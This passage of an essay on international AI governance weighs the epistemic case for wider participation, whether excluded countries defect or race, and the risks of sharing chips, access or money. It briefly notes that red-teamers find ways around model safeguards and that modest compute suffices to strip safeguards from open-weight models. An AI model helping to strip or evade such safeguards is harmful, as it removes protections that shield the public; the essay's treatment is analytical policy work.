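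Shared mistakes matter most when experts think a disaster is very unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (*Probing the Improbable*, 2008) point out that an expert's estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a developer calculates that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation rests on a mistake, and the real risk in that case is 1%, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), a hundred times the developer's figure. To reduce that risk, somebody has to check the argument, and people who don't share the developer's assumptions may be better at that.

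### When a larger group is more accurate

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for large groups, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. It applies to a yes-or-no question with a right answer, where every voter has the same chance of being right and errs independently. As the group grows, a majority vote becomes more reliable if that chance is above 50% and less reliable if it is below 50%.

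With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in 43.2%, so the majority is right 65% of the time. The last column of the table shows how often the majority is right if all the voters judge independently half the time and otherwise repeat one source, which is also right 60% of the time.

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time, but half the time all repeat one source |
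|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 62% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% | 69% |
| 193 | over 99% | under 1% | 80% |

If voters rely on a shared source, even an unlimited number of them could not be right more than 80% of the time. Nobody knows whether most people would have a better or worse than 50% chance of correctly judging whether a new AI model is dangerous.

New voters can also make a group less accurate, even when each of them is right more often than chance. Five independent experts who are each right 70% of the time will reach the correct decision by majority vote 84% of the time. Adding ten voters who are right 60% of the time raises this to 86%, but adding ten who are right 55% of the time lowers it to 79%. In the second case, counting each expert's vote about four times as much as a newcomer's would prevent the loss. Accuracy alone is therefore a weak argument for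 equal votes when some people clearly know more.

Experts can share errors too. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Adding more forecasters with the same outlook would have done little to improve these forecasts.

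Adding one outsider might improve a group's forecast more than adding many insiders. If 15 insiders estimate when AI will reach some ability, each with a typical error of 10 years and a correlation of 0.5 between any two insiders' errors, their average has a typical error of 7.3 years. Using 1,000 insiders only reduces it to 7.1. An outsider with a typical error of 14 years is a worse forecaster than any of them, but if the outsider's error is independent of theirs, adding that estimate to the original 15 with about a fifth of the total weight reduces the error to 6.5 years. Giving it half the weight would raise the error to 7.9, so the outsider helps only if the group gives that estimate less weight than the insiders' average.

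### Does diversity beat ability?

A vote only counts people's answers, but in a discussion they can improve on each other's ideas. In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem about this, which became famous for the claim that a diverse group can outperform a group of the ablest problem solvers. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small abstract example that satisfies the theorem's conditions. The next table presents it as three engineers improving a safety plan and shows which plan each would produce from each starting point.

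| Starting plan and its value | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.25) | B | A | B |
| B (0.5) | B | C | B |
| C (0.75) | D | C | C |
| D (1) | D | D | D |
| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Ana is the best engineer, but a team of copies of Ana averages only 0.75 because they all get stuck on plan B. Ben and Cleo together average 0.81 because Cleo can turn plan A into plan B and Ben can turn plan B into plan C. Ana and Ben together always reach the best plan.

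The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem was almost trivial and that its published version lacked a necessary assumption, that no two solutions are equally good. Romaniega agrees and also objects to how the theorem compares the groups. The "able" group consists of copies of the single best problem solver, who cannot help each other, while a large random group almost certainly includes that person and others who can help. For example, a group of ten engineers drawn at random from the three types has a 97% chance of including both an Ana and a Ben. Romaniega shows that ability beats diversity under assumptions he considers more realistic, which exclude copies.

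Hong and Page also ran computer simulations, and Thompson thought the random group succeeded in them because of randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer disputed this in 2019. In other simulations, Patrick Grim and colleagues found that experts do better when what they learn on one part of a problem also applies to the rest.

Wider participation helps when new members can make progress where the others are stuck, provided that everyone shares a goal and can recognise an improvement. Looking for ways around a model's safeguards meets both conditions fairly well, because a tester who finds one can demonstrate it to everyone. Estimating the chance that people will lose control of AI fails the second condition, because nobody can quickly check whether a revised estimate is better. Governments that want different things from AI also lack a shared goal.

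### Landemore's case for democratic judgment

The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses both ideas to defend democracy. She argues that discussion among many different people finds good options, and that a majority vote then reduces the remaining errors. Since nobody knows which problems will arise, nobody can choose the right experts in advance, so she considers a random sample of citizens a sensible way to keep a wide range of perspectives. *Open Democracy* (2020) proposes giving randomly selected citizens a central role in lawmaking.

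Romaniega replies that people disagree about values in politics, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions, and that applying the mathematics correctly would support giving more power to people with more ability. The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a related argument against democracy, that many voters are badly informed and their errors don't cancel out. If so, enlarging the electorate could make its judgments worse, as in the 40% column of the jury table.

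Citizens' assemblies partly answer Brennan's objection, because their members have time to study the evidence and question specialists. But the members of an assembly usually all hear the same specialists, so a bad choice of witnesses, such as only developers in an assembly on AI, could mislead all of them at once.

### Who studies existential risk?

The researchers who warn about AI may have blind spots. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) examined the study of existential risk, which covers human extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's potential. They traced the field's most influential work to a "techno-utopian approach", which holds that there is value in using technology to take humans beyond their present biology, that actions should be judged by the total well-being they produce, and that the distant future should be given overwhelming weight.

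Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief. Most of the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provided a disproportionate share of its funding.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative view can be correct, but they worry that it affects which remedies researchers take seriously. Someone who believes that humanity must reach technological maturity will regard a permanent halt to progress as a catastrophe in itself. They cite Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years but recommends research on safe AI instead of delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp want more people to help decide which risks are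 worth taking.

In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer reported that some scholars had tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely because they feared offending funders. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and whose donors support much of this research. Several funders replied that they welcomed the criticism, and the philosopher William MacAskill offered to fund more of it. One commenter thought the paper relied more on assertion than argument, gave no answer to the case for developing protective technologies first, and ignored the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process.

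The last point is a problem for any appeal to broad participation, because people who don't yet exist can't vote, though they have no vote in a company's boardroom either. Part of the original criticism is also now outdated. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, now wants a halt to frontier development, so at least some of these researchers came to take a halt seriously without any change in who had a vote.

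### How the public and experts see AI

Anthropic's employees expect much faster AI progress than the American public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of those staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the surveys covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, and both groups had similar views of what AI can do now.

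The survey can't show which group is right. Anthropic's staff have more experience with AI and may have seen unreleased models, but they also chose to join a company that is betting on rapid progress. Experience can also mislead. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. METR (2026) found reasons to doubt the large gains reported in its own survey, where METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects its staff were thinking of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

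Outside experts are less confident of rapid progress than the leading companies are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. A decision-maker who consults only one group of experts could easily mistake that group's opinion for a consensus.

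The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports results from the panel's April and May survey, which also included superforecasters and members of the public.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
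| Median forecast for the longest software tasks at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Share expecting AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42% |
| Share expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before it closed, a test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview raised the record to 3 hours and 6 minutes, above the public's forecast for the end of the year. The public seems to be the worst of the three groups at predicting AI capabilities, so adding many public forecasts with equal weight would probably make a joint forecast less accurate.

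The public expects slower AI progress than experts do and is still more pessimistic about the effects, so its worries don't come from an exaggerated idea of AI's progress. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 73% of experts but only 23% of the public are positive about AI's effect on jobs. Experts may understand the labour market better, or they may be less worried about losing their own jobs, and a survey of attitudes can't separate those explanations.

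The experts are more optimistic, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that many people who build AI, or who use it obsessively, worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity.

### What deliberation on AI has found

Surveys usually record people's opinions before they have had much reason to think about the subject. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. The participants' rules overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. Researchers trained one model on each set, and the model with the public's rules showed less social bias and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The result is unusually direct evidence that public input can improve a model, although the participants voted online without discussing the rules face to face.

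Meta and Stanford University held a more deliberative forum the same year. More than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. On average, they became more positive about AI. However, the forum was about how chatbots should behave, and the participants had no chance to decide whether Meta should build more capable models.

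Larger consultations reach more people but may involve no discussion among them. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and concerns. The interviews left out everyone who doesn't use Claude, including people who avoid it because they think AI is dangerous.

None of these exercises tested whether deliberation makes people better at estimating catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer in its 2022 tournament, when it asked experts and superforecasters to debate their forecasts and try to persuade each other. At the end, the median AI expert still saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of argument didn't close this eightfold gap between well-informed people, so a few weekends in a citizens' assembly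 are unlikely to settle the question.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

People can agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about whether to take it. Suppose everyone accepts that releasing a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in which each country would lose 100 units. If nothing goes wrong, the developer's country gains 5 units and every other country gains 0.5. On average, the developer's country gains about 4 units from the release, and each of the others loses about 0.5. More research on the model would not resolve this disagreement, because it arises from how much each country stands to gain.

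Expertise gives much less authority over this choice than over the 1% estimate. Britain's workplace safety regulator has used a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as a rough upper limit on what an industry may impose on the public. An engineer can calculate whether a chemical plant stays within the limit, but has no special insight into whether the neighbours should have to accept that risk.

A broad body could set such a limit for AI and leave the estimates to specialists. Its members would not need to see a developer's secrets or forecast AI's progress themselves. A majority vote on the limit would also prevent the most optimistic party from choosing it for everyone, as happens under the unilateralist's curse. This would use expert knowledge where it is strongest and give the people exposed to the risk some control over it.

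The division of labour works only if the experts roughly agree. If the body allowed at most a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, frontier AI would be acceptable by the median estimate of the tournament's superforecasters but not by that of its experts. Whoever appointed the panel would in effect make the decision, so the members would need a say in the appointments too, and they should probably insist on seeing the full range of estimates. Cremer and Kemp also warn that values affect the estimates themselves, since someone has to decide which losses count as catastrophic.

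Americans seem to want experts involved but don't trust AI companies. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*. Over 70% wanted the government to play a part in regulation. These answers make it hard to claim that the public has accepted the companies' judgment about how much risk to take, though they don't show who would decide best.

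*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing international AI summits into two tracks. A core group of leading AI countries and companies would discuss the governance of advanced AI, including risks that cross borders, while a wider set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The suggested criteria for joining the core group include technical capability and expert talent. These are good reasons to give a country a large part in estimating the risks, but not to let it decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

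## Does exclusion push countries to defect or race?

Defenders of wider decision rights argue that keeping countries out has its own dangers, because excluded countries may defect (refuse to cooperate with rules that others have made) or try to build frontier AI themselves. People who object to wider decision rights on safety grounds tend to weigh only the dangers of letting countries in.

### Forms of defection

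Few countries could afford to build a rival system, which is the most expensive way to defect. But a government that discovers an AI accident or a new way around a model's safeguards can defect at almost no cost by keeping quiet about it. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes American allies as already moving towards greater autonomy in intelligence.

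A country can also host developers who want to escape rules elsewhere. In shipping, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register over 40% of the world's tonnage, most of it for foreign owners. AI developers would need chips and electricity as well as lax laws, so fewer countries could host them. Other countries might steal technology, as A. Q. Khan did for Pakistan, or join another bloc. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) finds that India and the Gulf states are also offering AI technology to developing countries, so that bloc need not be China's.

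Giving a country a vote would prevent it from defecting only if it would have defected because it lacked one. A government that fears a hostile neighbour may want weapons or allies instead, and one that feels cheated may want money or medicine. Three cases from outside AI show how much these motives differ.

### India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. The five that qualified could keep their weapons, while other members had to renounce them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. Each of the five can also veto amendments. India refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several weapons in 1998, and Pakistan followed with its own tests within weeks.

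India took part in the negotiations as one of the eight non-aligned members of the committee in Geneva that worked on the text, and it argued there for stronger duties on the nuclear powers. It also had benefits, since Canada and the United States had already supplied it with reactors. But China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later, and India had tried without success to get security guarantees from the existing nuclear powers. Security was probably the main motive for refusing to sign, and a vote on how the treaty operated would have done little about China's bomb. Resentment of the treaty's two classes of country also made refusal popular at home.

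The treaty also has about 190 members, nearly all of which accepted the inferior status. Many had American or Soviet protection, or no serious enemy. So exclusion from a dangerous capability doesn't usually lead to defection, although one or two defectors can do a lot of damage.

### Indonesia's flu samples

By the end of 2006, 58 people in Indonesia had died of H5N1 bird flu, more than in any other country. Indonesia had been sending virus samples to laboratories in the World Health Organization's network, which used them to track mutations and passed strains on to vaccine makers. It stopped around the turn of the year, after its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia would have had to buy the vaccine at a price many of its people couldn't afford.

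Indonesia already had a vote in the WHO's assembly, equal to that of the United States. It mainly wanted affordable vaccine, but it also wanted a decision right: laboratories would need its consent before giving its samples to companies. Its refusal to share H5N1 samples left other countries with less warning of a possible pandemic, though H5N1 did not cause one. Indonesia resumed some sharing in 2007, and the dispute led to a new WHO agreement on flu samples in 2011.

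Of the three cases, this is the closest to a small country's position in AI. Indonesia could not make a rival vaccine in time, but it withheld something other countries needed for their own safety.

### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

In December 2010, when China produced nearly a tenth of the world's output, the members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to raise its share of the votes from about 4% to 6%. The United States would keep over 16%, enough to block the most important decisions, which need 85%. The reform required approval from the US Congress, which did not grant it until December 2015.

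In October 2013, China proposed a new development bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The United States urged its allies to stay away, but Britain applied to join in March 2015, and Germany, France and Italy soon followed. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members and planned capital of $100 billion. China has about 26% of the votes, and major decisions need 75%, so it has a veto much like the American one at the IMF.

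Missing votes plausibly mattered more here than in the other two cases. China did not need loans, and the stalled reform gave it a good argument for starting its own institution. But it also wanted work for its construction companies and influence over its neighbours, and it helped found another development bank in 2014. It might well have created both banks even if Congress had acted at once. The outcome was fairly harmless, as the new bank has financed many projects jointly with the World Bank. A second frontier AI project would not coexist so easily with the first.

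| Case | Did missing votes drive it? | Did missing benefits? | Did security? | What the country did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1968 | Slightly | No | Yes, mainly | Built the weapon |
| Indonesia, 2007 | Partly, over the use of its samples | Yes, mainly | Somewhat, through fear of a pandemic | Withheld information |
| China, 2013 | Yes, in large part | No | Somewhat, through regional rivalry | Founded a rival institution |

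These three cases were chosen because a country defected, so they can't show how often exclusion leads to defection. They do count against a simple version of the reply, which holds that giving countries votes prevents defection. Votes might have kept China inside the old institutions, but Indonesia had a vote and defected anyway.

### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and precautions slow them down.

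1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins.
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race.
4. A team values a safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The number e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

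Suppose n teams have all chosen the same safety level s, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is s × e × d/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by d. The two effects balance when s = μ/(ne), and teams choose that level, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. More teams therefore mean less safety, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

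Knowing rivals' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (e), so a smaller lead allows less caution. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the AI has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. The next table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
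|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of μ, so only the comparisons between them are meaningful. In every column, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. But if teams already know their own capability, learning their rivals' doesn't raise the risk and sometimes lowers it, because a team that finds itself far ahead can be careful and still win. Adding a team can also lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability and enmity is just 0.1, a third team lowers the risk from 39.4% to 37.5%, since the best of three is likely to be more capable than the best of two.

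Supporters of the safety objection can use this model to argue against anything that creates new racers, such as sharing weights or training methods. They can't use it to argue against giving others a vote, because a vote doesn't make anyone a developer. Their opponents can point out that exclusion may also add a racer. In the top row of the table, where teams know nothing, a third project raises the risk from 50% to 67% when enmity is 1. If enmity then fell by half for all three teams, the risk would drop to 33%.

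A say over how the winner uses its AI would make losing less frightening. So would a reliable share of the winner's profits, so the model supports compensation about as well as it supports votes. The model also leaves out binding agreements, so teams can react to what they learn about each other but can't promise to slow down together. In practice, they would need some of that knowledge to check that everyone was keeping such a promise.

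Later models qualify the result. *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2020) treats the race as a contest in which every team pays its research costs whether or not it wins. Only the most competitive teams find it worth entering, so few teams probably race. This supports the safety objection, because a weak country would stay out of the race even if it resented being excluded.

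*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models how strategies spread among developers who can copy whoever is doing well. When the prize is close, developers who skip precautions tend to win, and others copy them. When it is far off, developers who are careful as long as their rivals are careful can do better, and strict regulation may only slow useful work. As of late 2026, many developers believe the prize is close, which makes the dangerous case more relevant.

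### How allies reacted to the June 2026 cutoff

The US government excluded its allies from Anthropic's best models when it ordered the company to cut off foreign access. Anthropic announced the step on 12 June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency only days before, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the order risked discouraging foreign governments from building their future on American AI.

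Politicians said much the same. According to Kim (2026) in *Mythos Export Controls?*, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed how vulnerable a country becomes when it depends too much on particular models. On 16 June the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that France would adopt an AI model based on technology from the French company Mistral, and that its domestic intelligence agency would replace the American software firm Palantir with the French firm ChapsVision. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, as Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

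More announcements followed over the next six months. In July the EU invited bids for seven large computing centres (Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026)). In November the British state invested in Fractile, a company developing AI chips (UK government's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)). Canada added C$700 million to a fund that helps companies pay for computing, bringing the total to C$1 billion. Stan's *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (2026) reports that the fund will pay more if the computers are owned and run in Canada.

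On 2 December, European governments launched a joint laboratory for frontier AI, which the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) presents as a landmark for "sovereign AI research". It will start with just over €1 billion and should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The same day, Britain named the first two winners of a scheme to back domestic AI companies (UK government, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). Their contracts are worth a combined £5.1 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026).

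Very little of this is capacity to build frontier AI. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, in an interview that Reed published, estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build frontier models, or $125 billion a year. The European laboratory's initial budget is less than 1% of that annual figure. The EU has a much larger plan, worth €422 billion ($490 billion) over a decade, but that is about $49 billion a year, and it covers chips, cloud services and open-source software as well as AI. In June, Nolan noted that the European Commission had yet to confirm how it would finance the plan.

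The cutoff did not cause all of these efforts. The Commission published the €422 billion plan on 3 June, nine days before Anthropic disabled its models. Canada and Germany had launched an alliance on "sovereign technology" in February (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). By April, countries from France to South Korea and the United Arab Emirates were trying to build alternatives to American and Chinese systems, according to Goldman's *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (2026). The order seems to have given these efforts urgency and political support, but no one can know how much money they would have received without it.

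Britain and the EU also tried to regain access by lobbying for exemptions from the order, according to Chandler's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (2026). The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

So the allies hedged but did not defect. Their complaint was more like Indonesia's than China's, because they mostly asked for access or for systems of their own, and rarely for a vote on American decisions. A right to be consulted before a cutoff might have addressed their complaint, but a dependable contract might have done so too.

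### Four futures for middle powers

How far a country should go in building its own AI depends on what it would lose by relying on others. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), describes four scenarios based on how fast frontier AI advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap or open ones (the "frontier premium"). In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has the means and the motive to restrict its best models. Progress is slower, the gap is smaller, or both in the other three scenarios, "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage".

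An invented example shows why the gap matters. Suppose that access to the best American model is worth 100 units a year to a country, and that a home-grown model would cost 15 units a year and be worth 60 during a cutoff. Building it is worthwhile if the chance of losing access for the year is above 25% (15/60). If a free open-weight model would already be worth 55 in a cutoff, the home-grown one would add only 5, which is less than its cost even if a cutoff were certain. The same is true if the frontier is so far ahead that the home-grown model would be worth only 10.

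A national model therefore makes sense only in a fairly narrow range of futures. Winter-Levy and colleagues find that leverage over the AI supply chain is useful in almost all futures, and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. Chatham House likewise recommends that middle powers specialise until they are indispensable in one area. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that these countries should compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies.

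### Can excluded countries race at all?

This suggests a serious objection to the claim that exclusion causes racing. Most excluded countries cannot build frontier AI, so they can't join the race however they are treated. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Nolan cites. They also have the most power over frontier AI, and they still race. Giving Kenya or Belgium a vote would not end the rivalry between the United States and China, or between OpenAI and Anthropic.

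Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, thinks the gap will widen, because good models help build better ones and revenue pays for more chips. On this view, a country that defected by shutting out American AI would mainly hurt itself, because its companies would have to work with worse tools than their competitors. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) adds that smaller countries were already dangerously dependent before AI made it worse.

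I find no good answer to this where the fear is a new frontier project in a small country.

A country can also defect without training its own models, by keeping quiet about accidents, hosting a developer or running Chinese models. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, which gives excluded countries a supplier that American export controls can't block.

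### What middle powers control

A few excluded countries can also affect the race between the two leaders. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on German mirrors and lasers. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals. The German Marshall Fund concludes that no credible system of export controls on frontier AI can work without such countries.

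The Netherlands has never let ASML ship one of its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, largely at American request. If the Dutch government decided it was getting too little in return and relaxed that policy, China could eventually make far more AI chips, and the American lead would shrink. In the racing model, a smaller lead means less safety. So a country with no frontier developer could make the main race more dangerous, though no ally has threatened to do so over its exclusion from AI decisions.

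This leverage has limits. Chips already in American data centres would keep running if exports of new machines stopped, so the effect would take years, whereas the June order took effect in a day. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which lets Washington retaliate, and most of these countries rely on the United States for their defence. The forum post *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* advises them to use the United States' need for their help against China, but concedes that making sure they are rewarded is the hard part.

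Talent is harder for a government to use, because researchers can leave. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain educated many of its staff, but Google has owned the company since 2014 and educating those staff gave Britain no vote on its models. Markets give governments more leverage. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and to restrict dangerous models in a market of about 450 million people. This gives the EU a halt right on its own territory, and it did not need American consent to create it.

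The German Marshall Fund proposes a coalition of like-minded countries that together control the essential parts of the supply chain and agree on rules for access and safety. It thinks existing export control bodies are too slow for AI, partly because they have many members and decide by consensus. The safety objection to widening decision rights is based on the same concern about delay. Such a coalition would give a say to perhaps a dozen countries whose defection could do real damage. The risk of defection is therefore a much better argument for giving a vote to the Netherlands than to Barbados, whose claim rests on how much AI decisions affect it.

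## What can compensation make up for, and what risks does it carry?

A country such as Barbados cannot back its demand for a vote with a threat, because its defection would do little damage. Supporters of the safety objection would offer it benefits instead. Whether these can make up for not having a vote depends partly on what they are, and some benefits create the same dangers that the objection attributes to votes.

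### Resources, access and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, GovAI, 2025) describes three things that rich countries and AI companies could share.

They could share the resources used to develop AI, such as computing power, data, training for engineers and information about methods. For example, several governments could pay for a common pool of chips, much as European states share the particle accelerators at CERN, and give access to users who meet agreed criteria.

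They could also share access to finished systems, either over the internet or by publishing the weights. The US Export-Import Bank helps poorer countries finance purchases of American AI. It authorised nearly $8 million for this between January 2020 and September 2023, which is very little given the number of potential buyers worldwide.

Or they could share money. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. If the threshold were 0.1% of world output, or about $120 billion a year, and companies donated a tenth of anything above it, a company with a profit of $220 billion would give away $10 billion. That is about $14 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty.

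Cash is the most flexible of the three, because the recipient can spend it on clinics as easily as on AI. But Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary of the report, point out that money may not help countries that want to take part in developing AI and depend less on others. The full report suggests "sharing governance" as another kind of benefit. A role in making the rules is a share of power, though, and calling it a benefit obscures the choice that excluded countries face under the safety objection.

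### How much capability each benefit transfers

| What a country receives | What it can newly do | Whether the giver can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| A halt right | Stop a model or a training run | Only by changing or breaking the agreement |
| Restricted access to a model | Use the model under supervision, and copy some of its abilities through distillation | Yes, except for what users have already copied |
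| Cash | Buy anything on sale, including chips | No |
| Computing power in the giver's data centres | Run and alter open-weight models, and train new ones if the grant is large | Yes |
| Chips on its own territory | The same, without supervision | Hardly ever |

The risk from a computing grant depends heavily on its size. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in a large training run. A run of 10^27 operations, the size at which Forethought's draft treaty would require approval, then takes about 700 million chip-hours. That would take 79 years on 1,000 chips, but less than ten months on 100,000. The smaller pool also carries risk, since 1,000 chips are more than enough to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and run many copies of it.

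Cash can also buy capability. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, the same training run costs $1.4 billion. Cash is still safer to give than chips, because a cloud company can refuse a suspicious customer, while the owner of chips in a foreign data centre can use them however it wants.

Restricted access is a compromise. Barnett and Scher ask whether access over the internet, with light monitoring for misuse, could provide the benefits of widespread AI without the risks of proliferation. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview and the mass copying of Claude's answers suggest that such access would reduce those risks but not remove them.

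A halt right transfers no technology. Its holder needs some evidence about a model's dangers, but there are ways to provide it without handing over weights or training methods. The right carries other risks, such as false alarms and blackmail, but these are unrelated to leaks. The leakage premise of the safety objection therefore counts more against a generous gift of chips than against a halt right.

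The premise about authoritarian governments has the same problem. Chips and models can help a government watch its citizens, unlike a vote on someone else's training run. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers an international body that would spread access to advanced AI, and says it might have to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that accept common rules. The governments that most worry proponents of the safety objection would then receive neither votes nor technology, so compensation wouldn't make up for their exclusion.

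Only the premise about delay, then, clearly favours sharing benefits over sharing votes, and it does not do so when the benefit is chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that if many states acquire large amounts of computing capacity, they may find it harder to coordinate on using it responsibly. A gift of 100,000 chips could give a country the practical power to block a worldwide pause in training, even if the donors had refused it a formal veto.

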